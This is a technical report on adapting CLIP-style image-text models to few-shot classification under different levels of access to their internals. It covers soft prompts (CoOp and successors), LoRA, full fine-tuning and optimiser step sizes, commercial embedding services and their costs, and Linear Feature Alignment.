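# Adapting CLIP-style models with and without access to their internals

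## How CLIP classifies images and what its owner may let a user see

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that together score how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and many later models use the same design. A user can classify images with such a model without training anything, by listing the class names and choosing the one that scores highest for each image. This works well on photographs of everyday things but poorly on specialised material such as satellite images, so users commonly adapt the model to their own task with a few labelled examples.

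How users can adapt a CLIP-style model depends on what its owner allows. A user who has the weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate how to change a prompt so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. A user who can reach the model only through a company's server must instead search by trial and error, work with the server's outputs, or train a substitute model.

### From a picture to a probability

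Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that each image's embedding pointed more in the direction of its own text's embedding and less in the direction of the embeddings of the other 32,767 texts.

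Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. To sort a picture into one of K classes, the user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}" and runs the K sentences through the text encoder, which gives the embeddings w₁ to w_K. The image encoder gives one embedding, f. The rule for the probability of class i, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, write it, is

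p(i | image) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

The exponentials and the division make up the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores. CLIP learned τ during training. Radford's team started it at 0.07 and did not let the multiplier 1/τ rise above 100, because training became unstable beyond that.

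Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf" and 0.20 with "a photo of a car". Multiplying by 100 gives 28, 25 and 20. The softmax depends only on the differences between these numbers, so subtracting 28 from each does not change the result. The exponentials of 0, −3 and −8 are 1, 0.0498 and 0.0003, and dividing each by their sum gives about 95% for dog, 5% for wolf and 0.03% for car. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would have given 51%, 33% and 16%. The apparent confidence therefore comes largely from τ, which does not change the order of the classes set by the embeddings.

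The K text embeddings act as fixed weights in a linear classifier, and *Generative Models* (2026) still describes them this way. A user can therefore compute and store them once, and classifying each new image then requires only one pass through the image encoder and K dot products.

Rewording the template therefore also changes every one of those weights. If another wording raised the wolf's similarity from 0.25 to 0.29 and left the rest unchanged, the answer would change to wolf, at 73%. Wording matters partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 object classes, has two classes called "crane", the bird and the machine, and that "boxer" in a set of pet photographs could mean an athlete or a dog. Wording also matters because the training texts were mostly full sentences, so a bare noun is unusual input.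 Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5. Meaning doesn't fully explain the effect, though. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues gained more than 5 points by adding the word "a" before the class name.

### Text, soft and visual prompts

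A text prompt (or hard prompt) consists of ordinary words. CLIP's text encoder first splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152, and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. Anyone can read a text prompt and send it to any service that accepts text. Finding a good one is hard because four tokens allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and a search can't try values between two words.

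A soft prompt skips the lookup and replaces the words with learned vectors, which can hold any values. The default version that Zhou's team tested puts 16 of these vectors before the class name, which gives 16 × 512 = 8,192 adjustable numbers. These numbers vary smoothly, so small improvements can accumulate. But the result doesn't correspond to readable text, so a service that accepts only typed words can't accept it.

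A visual prompt changes the picture instead, for example by adding a learned frame around it or a faint overlay across it. In their survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers used "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They proposed keeping the first term for changes to pixels and the second for vectors inserted among the image encoder's own tokens. Any service that takes images will take a changed one, but inserting vectors requires access to the model's internals. In this report, "visual prompt" means a change to the pixels.

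### What a gradient is, and why it needs the weights

Adapting a prompt means lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on the labelled examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.05 if the animal is a dog and 3.05 if it is a wolf.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that number rises a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every number a small step against its slope. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single pass from the loss back through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies by that layer's own slopes, which depend on the layer's weights and on the values that passed through it. This is why tuning a prompt requires the weights even though they never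 change. For a soft prompt, backpropagation has to go through the whole text encoder, and for a visual prompt, the whole image encoder.

Computing exact gradients requires access only to the weights between the adjustable numbers and the loss. A user who receives embeddings can therefore add a small layer after them and train it with exact gradients, because none of the owner's weights lie between that layer and the loss. A user who wants to tune something in front of a closed encoder has to estimate the gradients by changing the numbers slightly and comparing losses. If the user changes one number at a time, a single step on the 8,192-number soft prompt takes 8,193 evaluations of the loss. Zeroth-order optimisation needs fewer evaluations because it changes many numbers at once, but its gradient estimates are noisier.

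### The k-shot test

Most papers on adapting CLIP follow a test that Zhou and colleagues set out. Experimenters adapt the model on k labelled images per class, where k is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and measure its accuracy on the full test set, averaged over three runs. The 11 datasets are ImageNet, Caltech101, OxfordPets (37 breeds), StanfordCars (196 models), Flowers102, Food101, FGVCAircraft (100 types), SUN397 (scenes), DTD (47 textures), EuroSAT (10 kinds of land in satellite photographs) and UCF101 (101 human actions, one frame from each video). "16-shot" therefore means 16,000 labelled images on ImageNet and 160 on EuroSAT.

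The point of comparison is the zero-shot baseline, the unadapted model with a hand-written prompt. Three things about it are easy to miss.

CLIP's accuracy depends on its image encoder, so an accuracy figure means little unless the encoder is named. CLIP comes in several sizes. On ImageNet, Zhou's team measured 58.2% with the ResNet-50 encoder and 66.7% with ViT-B/16, while Radford's team reached 76.2% with their best model.

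The hand-written prompts also differ from dataset to dataset ("{class} texture." for DTD, "a centered satellite photo of {class}." for EuroSAT). *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treats OpenAI's best templates as an upper bound on what a person could write, because the search for them used accuracy on the test set. A zero-shot baseline with these templates uses no labelled images at adaptation time, but labelled images were used earlier to choose its prompts. Zero-shot CLIP is also a strong baseline. Radford and colleagues found that it did as well on average as a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own features with four images per class.

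Finally, papers usually test on 11 to 13 datasets, but the selection varies. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), whose method AReS trains a local model on a service's answers, used ten. It left out ImageNet, Caltech101 and FGVCAircraft and added German traffic signs and street-view house numbers, on which zero-shot CLIP gets 21.0% and 17.9%, compared with an average of 57.2% over all ten. Datasets with so much room for improvement tend to raise the average gain, so it would be a mistake to compare averages from different papers without checking which datasets they used.

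### What an owner can allow

With the weights, a user can do everything described so far, including exact gradients for any kind of prompt. This is white-box access.

An owner could keep the weights private and still let users feed vectors into the text encoder in place of words. Users could then tune these vectors, called a soft prompt, by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. This arrangement is convenient for research but odd for a product. Google, Amazon and Cohere all sell embedding services, and none lists prompt vectors among the accepted inputs.

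The service may instead take only ordinary images and text and return their embeddings. The user then applies the classification rule locally, chooses the temperature, and can train anything placed after the embeddings, but cannot get an exact gradient for the text prompt or the pixels. Both this arrangement and the one with prompt vectors count as gray-box access.

The next kind of service takes pictures, and perhaps text, and returns one probability per class. A user who knows the multiplier can work out every difference between the similarities from these probabilities, but not their common level. In the worked example, the ratio of 95.2% to 4.7% has a natural logarithm of 3, so with a multiplier of 100 the two similarities differed by 0.03. The probabilities also respond to small changes, which is what matters most to someone tuning a prompt.

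A user who receives only a label can't see how much a better prompt has raised the probability of the right class. If it rises from 60% to 90%, the label stays the same. The user can only measure how many labelled images the model classifies correctly, and with one image for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, measured accuracy changes in steps of ten percentage points. These last two levels are both black-box access, but they differ so much that it is worth checking exactly what the model returns.

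Papers classify levels of access differently. In the AReS paper, Zhang and colleagues use a table to sort earlier methods by what the user sends (inputs or embeddings) and what the user gets back (features or predictions). They call any method that needs embeddings on either side "translucent-box". They describe their own setting, images in and probabilities out, as the strictest, and the table has no separate entry for a service that returns only a label. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead author, presents BETA, a method for adapting a closed model to unlabelled images with the help of a small open one. Its table instead sorts methods by whether they need parameters, tokens, features or gradients, though "black-box" again means a raw image in and a vector of probabilities out.

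Liu and colleagues define a black-box model more strictly, as one that takes an image and a text prompt and returns only a predicted label. They consider embeddings and raw output scores "privileged" information. Raw scores and probabilities carry nearly the same information, as the logarithm above shows, so Liu's team and the two Zhang papers disagree in substance about what counts as black-box access. For example, the AReS table lists BlackVIP, which learns a visual prompt from estimated gradients, among the strict closed-box methods, but Liu's team discuss it under the heading of white-box baselines.

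| The user sends | The user gets back | Zhang and colleagues (AReS) | Zhang and colleagues (BETA) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything, and holds the weights | everything, gradients included | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| prompt vectors | probabilities | translucent-box | gray-box | not black-box |
| images and words | embeddings | translucent-box | gray-box | not black-box |
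| images | probabilities | closed-box, "strictest" | black-box | not black-box |
| images and words | a label | no separate entry | no separate entry | black-box |

### What is really closed

OpenAI published CLIP's weights along with the paper, and anyone can download them. Most "black-box" experiments on CLIP therefore use a model that the experimenters run on their own machines and whose internals they choose not to use. Liu's team write that they use CLIP to "emulate" a closed model.

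This simulation is a reasonable controlled test because it lets researchers compare a restricted method with an unrestricted one on the same network. But a simulated service charges no fees, and it may respond differently from the closed models people actually pay to use. Both Zhang papers also report tests on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. The AReS experiments included OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was less sensitive than expected to the small image changes that many black-box methods depend on.

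The closest commercial relatives of CLIP in 2026 are multimodal embedding services. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced Google's service in March and named classification among its uses. The service takes text, images, video, audio and PDF files. According to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page, it accepts up to 8,192 input tokens and returns 128 to 3,072 numbers. The specification in Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* lists embeddings as the only output.

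Amazon's counterpart, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, dates from October 2025. It accepts images, and up to about 8,000 tokens of text or 30 seconds of video or audio, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). AWSInsider's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings Unifies Text Image Video and Audio Search* (2025) lists four output sizes, from 256 to 3,072 numbers. Cohere sells Embed 5 in a Pro and a Fast version. Both accept text, images or a page that mixes the two, and return a single vector of 256 to 2,048 numbers.

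A single pass over a dataset costs almost nothing. Google publishes its own prices and halves them for work sent in batches. The Amazon figures below come from a reseller's May 2026 listing, Future AGI's *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0*. For Cohere, the price tracker CloudPrice's *Cohere Embed 4* lists Embed 5 Fast at $0.40 per million image tokens. The price per image assumes that Embed 5 counts tokens as its predecessor did, which is about 1,610 tokens for a 512 by 512 pixel image according to Oracle's *Cohere Embed 4 (New)* page. The last column gives the price of one pass over ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

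| Service | Text, per million tokens | One image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.20 | $0.00012 | $6 |
| Amazon Nova | $0.135 | $0.00006 | $3 |
| Cohere Embed 5 Fast | $0.08 | about $0.00064 | about $32 |

Methods that query the same images repeatedly can be expensive to run through a paid service. Zhang and colleagues counted 754 million single-image calls for BlackVIP in training and testing across their ten datasets, which would cost about $90,000 at Google's standard image price. Making the same calls to a downloaded copy of CLIP takes only electricity and time.

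So the embedding services on sale are gray-box. Their customers get more than is assumed in the "strict" black-box papers, because they can compute the probabilities from the embeddings. Some services do return probabilities, including Clarifai, the one used in the BETA experiments. However, the AReS paper classes Clarifai with standard vision models, which have a fixed list of labels, so the user cannot supply new class names.

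None of the three embedding services takes free-text class names and returns only a label. The closest alternative is a general chat model. Google sells several that read text and images and write text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. A user can list the class names in the prompt and ask the model to choose one. This matches the access Liu's team had in mind, except that a chat model generates its answer as text and can give one that isn't on the list.

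Liu and colleagues, writing as outsiders, say owners withhold weights because of privacy and legal concerns. Amazon, in its *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* service card, presents the arrangement as a convenience because customers have no machines to manage. Liu and colleagues also warn that releasing embeddings or raw scores could help someone copy a model without permission. Google, Amazon and Cohere evidently accept that risk, since they sell embeddings.

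## Learning prompt vectors with full access: CoOp and its successors

CoOp, short for Context Optimization, learns a soft prompt for CLIP by gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to replace the trial and error of writing templates by hand. It needs white-box access only to the text encoder, because the gradient doesn't pass through the image encoder.

### How CoOp trains a prompt

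The prompt for class i consists of M learned vectors followed by the ordinary word vectors of the class name:

tᵢ = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, nameᵢ]

The text encoder g turns this sequence into the text embedding wᵢ = g(tᵢ), which enters the classification rule as usual. Training minimises the usual loss, called cross-entropy, averaged over the n labelled images, where y is the correct class:

L(v₁, …, v_M) = −(1/n) Σ log [ exp(cos(g(t_y), f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(g(tⱼ), f) / τ) ]

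The vectors are the only part of this formula that training changes.

Suppose the photograph whose similarities were 0.28 with dog, 0.25 with wolf and 0.20 with car shows a wolf. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's similarity is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, all multiplied by 1/τ. With 1/τ at 100, the slopes are +95.2 for dog, −95.3 for wolf and +0.03 for car. Raising wolf's similarity and lowering dog's therefore reduces the loss, while changing car's has little effect. Backpropagation carries these slopes back through the frozen text encoder to the learned vectors. Since all classes share these vectors, a change that separates wolves from dogs also shifts the other classes' embeddings a little.

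Zhou's team also tried giving each class its own 16 vectors, which raises the number of trainable parameters on ImageNet from 8,192 to 8.2 million. Shared vectors worked better on average, mainly with fewer than eight training images per class. Separate vectors did better on textures and satellite photographs, particularly with 16 images per class.

Training starts from random vectors and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the vectors after each batch of images. On most datasets, it makes up to 50 passes over the training images in the 1-shot case and up to 200 in the 16-shot case. After training, classifying an image takes no more computation than with zero-shot CLIP.

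### The original results

Zhou's team ran their main tests with the ResNet-50 encoder. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat the hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over the 11 datasets. It gained more than 45 points on EuroSAT, more than 20 on DTD and 4.8 on ImageNet (from 58.2% to 63.0%), but little on OxfordPets and Food101. The team blamed noisy training images, some with wrong labels, for the poor result on Food101. On average, two images per class were enough for CoOp to beat the hand-written prompts by a decent margin.

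Passing learned vectors through the text encoder seems to help more than training a few thousand parameters after it, at least on ImageNet. CoOp reached 63.0% there. When Zhou's team trained parameters after the encoder instead, a learned bias added to the text embeddings reached 60.9%, and a learned transformation layer reached 58.9%.

Fine-tuning the whole image encoder in the same study reduced accuracy to 18.3%, forty points below the unadapted model. Results like this persuaded many researchers that full fine-tuning can't work with so few images, a conclusion that now looks wrong.

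Zhou's team looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the learned vectors. Those for OxfordPets included "fluffy" and "paw", but most of the rest had no visible connection to the task. The vectors also transfer poorly from one version of CLIP to another.

### Classes the prompt never saw

One attraction of CLIP is that a user can add a class by typing its name. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that CoOp damages this ability. They split each dataset's classes in half, trained on 16 images per class in one half (the base classes), and tested on each half separately, with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The averages below, taken over the 11 datasets, are higher than ordinary k-shot averages partly because each test includes only half as many classes.

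| Method | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| MaPLe | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| EvoPrompt (2026) | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Compared with hand-written prompts, CoOp gained 13 points on the classes it was trained on (the base classes) and lost 11 on new ones. On Flowers102, it reached 97.6% on base classes but only 59.7% on new ones, where a hand-written prompt gets 77.8%. CoOp's loss contains only the base classes, so nothing in it limits how the learned vectors affect other class names. OpenAI tuned the hand-written prompts on test data that included the "new" classes, which favours them in this comparison, but probably not by 11 points.

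The team's remedy, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network called Meta-Net takes the image embedding f and produces one vector, h(f), which CoCoOp adds to each of the learned vectors:

vₘ(f) = vₘ + h(f)

Meta-Net reduces the embedding from 512 numbers to 32 and expands it again, using about 33,000 trainable parameters. Zhou and colleagues compare the result to an image caption because it describes the individual image, so it should depend less on a particular list of classes. CoCoOp recovered most of the accuracy lost on new classes, but its accuracy on the base classes fell by about two points.

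This method is slower because the prompts change with every image, so the user can no longer compute the text embeddings once and store them. On ImageNet, each image requires 1,000 passes through the text encoder, both in training and in use.

MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning, 2023) puts learned vectors into several layers of both encoders and links the two sets so that they adapt together. It was slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on new classes and nearly matched CoOp on base classes. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MaPLe trains 3.6 million parameters, more than 400 times as many as CoOp. Unlike CoOp, MaPLe also needs gradients through the image encoder.

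MaPLe can still overfit. When Zhang and colleagues tracked its training on ImageNet, accuracy rose on both base and new classes at first, then kept rising on the base classes but fell on the new ones. Their method, EvoPrompt, adds a penalty for moving the embeddings away from those of the original CLIP. It also freezes the directions of earlier updates, so later training can change only the size of those updates.

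### Changing the weights with LoRA

A prompt changes what goes into a fixed network. Someone who holds the weights can also change the network itself, and with it the visual details that end up in an image embedding. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with few trainable numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ of p rows and q columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has p rows and r columns, and A has r rows and q columns, where the rank r is small. A 768 by 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but with r = 2, B and A together contain only 3,072. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its original speed.

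Maxime Zanella and Ismail Ben Ayed applied LoRA to few-shot CLIP in 2024 under the name CLIP-LoRA, which remains a hard baseline to beat. *SD-LoRA* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP-LoRA with ViT-B/16 averages 72.5% over the 11 datasets with one image per class and 83.0% with 16.

Changing weights can also make a model forget. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, identify one cause, which they call intruder dimensions. These are output directions that a layer's fine-tuned matrix can produce but that lie almost entirely outside the main directions of the original matrix, W₀. LoRA can introduce them because its update, BA, is not constrained by W₀. Their alternative only rescales each input of a layer, so the adapted matrix can produce only directions that W₀ already could. They found less forgetting than with LoRA at comparable accuracy.

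SD-LoRA, from November 2026, keeps the low-rank matrices B and A but trains them differently. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and condenses them into one embedding, which can lose the small details that distinguish two kinds of aircraft or flower. During training, Mohammad and colleagues attach a second network, the teacher, that works directly on the patches. It connects each patch to its neighbours, to the vector for the whole image and to the text embeddings of the classes, and makes its own prediction. The teacher takes its patches from the same LoRA-adapted encoder, so the gradient of its loss also updates B and A. Another loss term pulls the teacher's representation of an image towards the average embedding of its class.

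After training, the user discards the teacher and keeps only the adapted encoder and a cache of the labelled images' embeddings. A new image gets the usual similarity scores, plus a bonus for each class whose stored images it resembles.

With ViT-B/16, SD-LoRA averages 74.9% with one image per class and 85.0% with 16, about two points above CLIP-LoRA in both cases. Part of that lead comes from the cache and from training on larger images. On four datasets, CLIP-LoRA with a cache scored 70.8% with one image per class and 82.9% with 16. Larger training images raised these scores to 71.3% and 83.4%, and adding the teacher raised them to 73.1% and 85.1%, a further gain of just under two points in each case.

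The results on new classes are harder to accept. SD-LoRA averages 86.6%, compared with 80.7% for the best rival. On Flowers102, it scores 98.2% on both new classes and the classes it was trained on, while no rival exceeds 82.7% on the new ones. It would be wise to wait for a replication before relying on these figures.

### Full fine-tuning and the choice of optimiser

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. In the other November paper, *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) fine-tuned both encoders on the 11 datasets with several optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. All runs used 30 passes over the data, batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.0001. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, ViT-B/16 averaged 10.3% accuracy with one image per class and 31.1% with 16, compared with 64.1% without any training. With plain SGD,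 it averaged 72.8% and 83.0%.

SGD changes each weight by the learning rate η times the weight's slope. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the slope and v of its square, and changes the weight by η × m/√v. At the first step both averages reflect a single slope g, so m/√v equals g/|g|, which is +1 or −1. With η at 0.0001, nearly every weight moves by 0.0001, however small its slope, while SGD would move a weight with a slope of 0.001 by only 0.0000001. On EuroSAT, OxfordPets and DTD, the team measured first steps 82, 213 and 126 times as large with Adam as with SGD. Steps that large move the model away from what it learned in pre-training.

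Mrabah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shortage of images. With so few images, v is too small, and dividing by its square root makes the step too long. They found that Adam's steps were about three times as long as they would have been with the full training set. That effect is real, but a factor of three doesn't account for factors of 82 to 213. The first-step arithmetic doesn't depend on the number of images, so most of the excess probably comes from giving Adam a learning rate that suits SGD.

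Their control experiments fit this reading. When they scaled down Adam's learning rate once, so that its first step matched SGD's, its average accuracy over six datasets and all five shot levels rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. Lower learning rates and a gradual warm-up also made Adam work. So step size decides whether full fine-tuning works, and the optimiser matters because it sets the step size. SGD is still the safer choice, because in 1-shot tests on DTD and UCF101 it beat Adam at all four learning rates from 0.01 to 0.00001 and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

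Mrabah's team suspect that full fine-tuning got its bad reputation from experiments with Adam and its variants. They also report that full fine-tuning with SGD beats CoOp, LoRA and other light methods on average, but this claim is weaker because they trained CoOp with Adam and with separate vectors for each class, a version that Zhou's team had found mostly worse with few images. The CLIP-LoRA averages in the SD-LoRA paper, 72.5% and 83.0%, are also nearly the same as those for full fine-tuning with SGD.

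The table below gives averages over the 11 datasets. The MaPLe, CLIP-LoRA and SD-LoRA rows come from Mohammad and colleagues and the rest from Mrabah and colleagues, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Encoder | Method | 1-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot CLIP (no training) | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | Full fine-tuning, SGD | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot CLIP (no training) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
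| ViT-B/16 | MaPLe | 66.4% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-LoRA | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning, Adam | 10.3% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning, SGD | 72.8% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | SD-LoRA | 74.9% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot CLIP (no training) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | Full fine-tuning, SGD | 78.3% | 86.9% |

Choosing a larger encoder can help as much as adapting a smaller one. ViT-L/14 with no training comes within two points of ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on one image per class.

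### Time, memory and hosting

Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less time. Mrabah et al. timed 16-shot training on SUN397 (6,352 labelled images) with ViT-B/16. LoRA took 19 minutes, full fine-tuning with SGD took 20, and CoOp took 78. CoOp was faster per pass over the data, at about 23 seconds compared with 40 for full fine-tuning, but it made 200 passes instead of 30. Three methods that freeze both encoders and train only a small component on top of the embeddings finished in 2, 4 and 9 minutes.

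Memory depends first on how many numbers the optimiser keeps. The weight matrices in ViT-B/16's two encoders take up 468 MiB. SGD also stores a gradient for each weight, which doubles this to 936 MiB, and Adam's two running averages double it again to 1,872 MiB. LoRA with rank 2 needs only 475.5 MiB because it keeps gradients and averages for half a million numbers.

These counts leave out activations, the values that pass through each layer, which must stay in memory until backpropagation reaches that layer. For CoOp, they can take more memory than everything else. CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers and represents each of a prompt's 77 tokens with 512 numbers, so storing one set of activations per layer takes about 1.9 MB per prompt. For ImageNet's 1,000 class prompts, that comes to 1.9 GB, four times the size of the weights, and in practice each layer stores several sets. CoCoOp needs a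 new set of prompts for every image in a batch, so eight images would require 8,000 prompts. This is why Zhou's team found that it was slow to train and used much more memory than CoOp.

CoOp's learned vectors take up only 32 kilobytes and a rank-2 LoRA about 2 megabytes, while full fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model for every task. In each case the user also has to host the model for as long as the classifier is in use. This is easy with OpenAI's CLIP, which runs on a single graphics card.

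## Adapting the embeddings a service returns: Linear Feature Alignment

A user who can't get a model's weights may still be able to buy its embeddings, as customers of Google, Amazon and Cohere do. Linear Feature Alignment (LFA) needs no other access to the model. It multiplies every image embedding by one learned matrix to move it closer to the text embedding of its class. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues at Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge introduced the method in *Black Box Few-Shot Adaptation for Vision-Language models* (2023). Training uses gradients, but they pass only through the matrix, which the user applies to the model's output on their own machine.

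### A matrix in place of a soft prompt

CoOp's learned vectors affect the classifier only by moving the text embeddings of the classes. Ouali's team asked whether a matrix could make the same move. They put the text embeddings of the bare class names into the rows of a matrix Y, and the embeddings that a trained soft prompt gives for the same classes into the rows of Y′. They then looked for the matrix W that minimises

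‖YW − Y′‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Classifying with YW instead of Y′ gave the same accuracy on DTD, and 39.9% instead of 40.1% on FGVCAircraft.

This match is limited evidence because DTD has only 47 classes and FGVCAircraft 100, while CLIP's embeddings have at least 512 dimensions. With fewer classes than dimensions, some matrix will map the class embeddings exactly to any chosen positions, provided no class embedding is a linear combination of the others. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would have been a harder test. For a short, fixed list of classes, a matrix applied after the encoder can reproduce the effect of a soft prompt placed before it. The difficulty is finding the matrix without first training the soft prompt, because that training requires access to the model's weights.

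### Fitting the matrix

LFA applies its matrix to the image embeddings instead of the class embeddings. Applying the transposed matrix to the class embeddings would give the same dot products, because for an image embedding x and a class embedding y, the dot product of xW with y equals that of x with yWᵀ.

Let X hold the embeddings of the labelled images, one per row, and let T hold the text embedding of each image's class in the same order. LFA starts from a classical problem called orthogonal Procrustes:

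minimise ‖XW − T‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles, so two images that were similar before stay similar. Multiplying out the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖T‖² − 2 trace(WᵀXᵀT), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W is the one that makes the trace largest. Singular value decomposition factors XᵀT into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The solution is then

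W_op = UVᵀ

On ImageNet, this matrix lowered the classifier's accuracy from 62.8% (zero-shot CLIP with bare class names) to 52.5%. Ouali's team attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters. Another weakness is that the objective pulls each image towards its own class without regard to how close that brings it to other classes. The same step raised accuracy on DTD and FGVCAircraft, where CLIP's original alignment was poor.

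To limit the damage, LFA moves the solution most of the way back towards the identity matrix I, which leaves embeddings unchanged:

W_β = W_op − β(W_op − I) = (1 − β)W_op + βI

Each class score then becomes a weighted average of the original CLIP's zero-shot score and the Procrustes score, with weight β on the zero-shot score. Setting β to 0.9 brought ImageNet accuracy to 64.8%, and any value from 0.6 to 0.9 worked about equally well.

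Many images still lay closer to several wrong classes than to their own. A common cause in high-dimensional spaces is hubs, which are points that turn up as near neighbours of a great many others. A class embedding that is a hub attracts images from other classes. LFA therefore refines W by gradient descent on a re-ranking loss. For an image x of class c, the loss is

ℓ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ max(‖xW − y_c‖ − ‖xW − yⱼ‖ + mⱼ, 0), with mⱼ = (1 − y_c·yⱼ)/4

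The sum runs over the k class embeddings nearest to xW, where k is usually three. The term for class j drops to zero once the image is closer to its own class than to class j by at least the margin mⱼ. Suppose the text embeddings of "wolf" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and those of "wolf" and "car" 0.7. A photograph of a wolf must then be closer to "wolf" than to "dog" by at least 0.025, and closer to "wolf" than to "car" by at least 0.075, for both terms to be zero.

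The table gives 16-shot accuracy with ViT-B/16 after each step. The last row skips the Procrustes solution and starts the refinement from unchanged embeddings.

| Step | ImageNet | FGVCAircraft | DTD | Food101 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, bare class names | 62.8% | 22.1% | 45.1% | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 52.5% | 27.9% | 63.4% | 78.8% | 93.4% |
| Step back towards identity | 64.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 85.5% | 94.7% |
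| Refinement | 71.7% | 45.1% | 72.7% | 87.5% | 95.9% |
| Refinement only | 71.6% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 87.2% | 95.9% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from refinement. The closed-form Procrustes initialization adds 1.7 points on FGVCAircraft and almost nothing on the other datasets, so a user could leave it out and lose little.

### Three minutes against three hours

With ViT-B/16 on 16-shot ImageNet, LFA reached 72.61% accuracy in 3 minutes 9 seconds on one graphics card. CoOp took 3 hours 22 minutes to reach 71.92%. LFA took 2 minutes 37 seconds to compute the embeddings, 4 seconds to find the Procrustes solution and 28 seconds to refine it. CoOp is slower because it runs the class prompts forwards and backwards through the text encoder at every training step, while LFA uses each encoder once and stores the results.

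That also makes LFA cheap to run through a paid service. Ouali's team used five crops of each training image. For 16-shot ImageNet, that comes to 80,000 images, which would cost about $10 to embed at Google's standard price. Each image the user classifies afterwards requires one more call.

With 16 images per class, LFA averaged 81.2% over the 11 datasets, compared with 79.7% for CoOp. LFA's largest gain was on EuroSAT, where it scored 87.3% and CoOp scored 80.9%. LFA was slightly behind CoOp on StanfordCars.

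A matrix fitted to one set of classes may not suit others, so LFA keeps a second matrix for new classes. This matrix starts as the identity and receives only the early refinement updates, before W becomes too specific to the training classes. With both matrices, LFA averaged 83.6% on base classes and 74.6% on new ones. On new classes, CoOp averaged 63.2% and zero-shot CLIP 74.2%. LFA's results assume that the user knows whether an image belongs to a base class or a new one. Averaging the two matrices removes this assumption, but it lowered accuracy on new classes by up to about one point in the three datasets tested.

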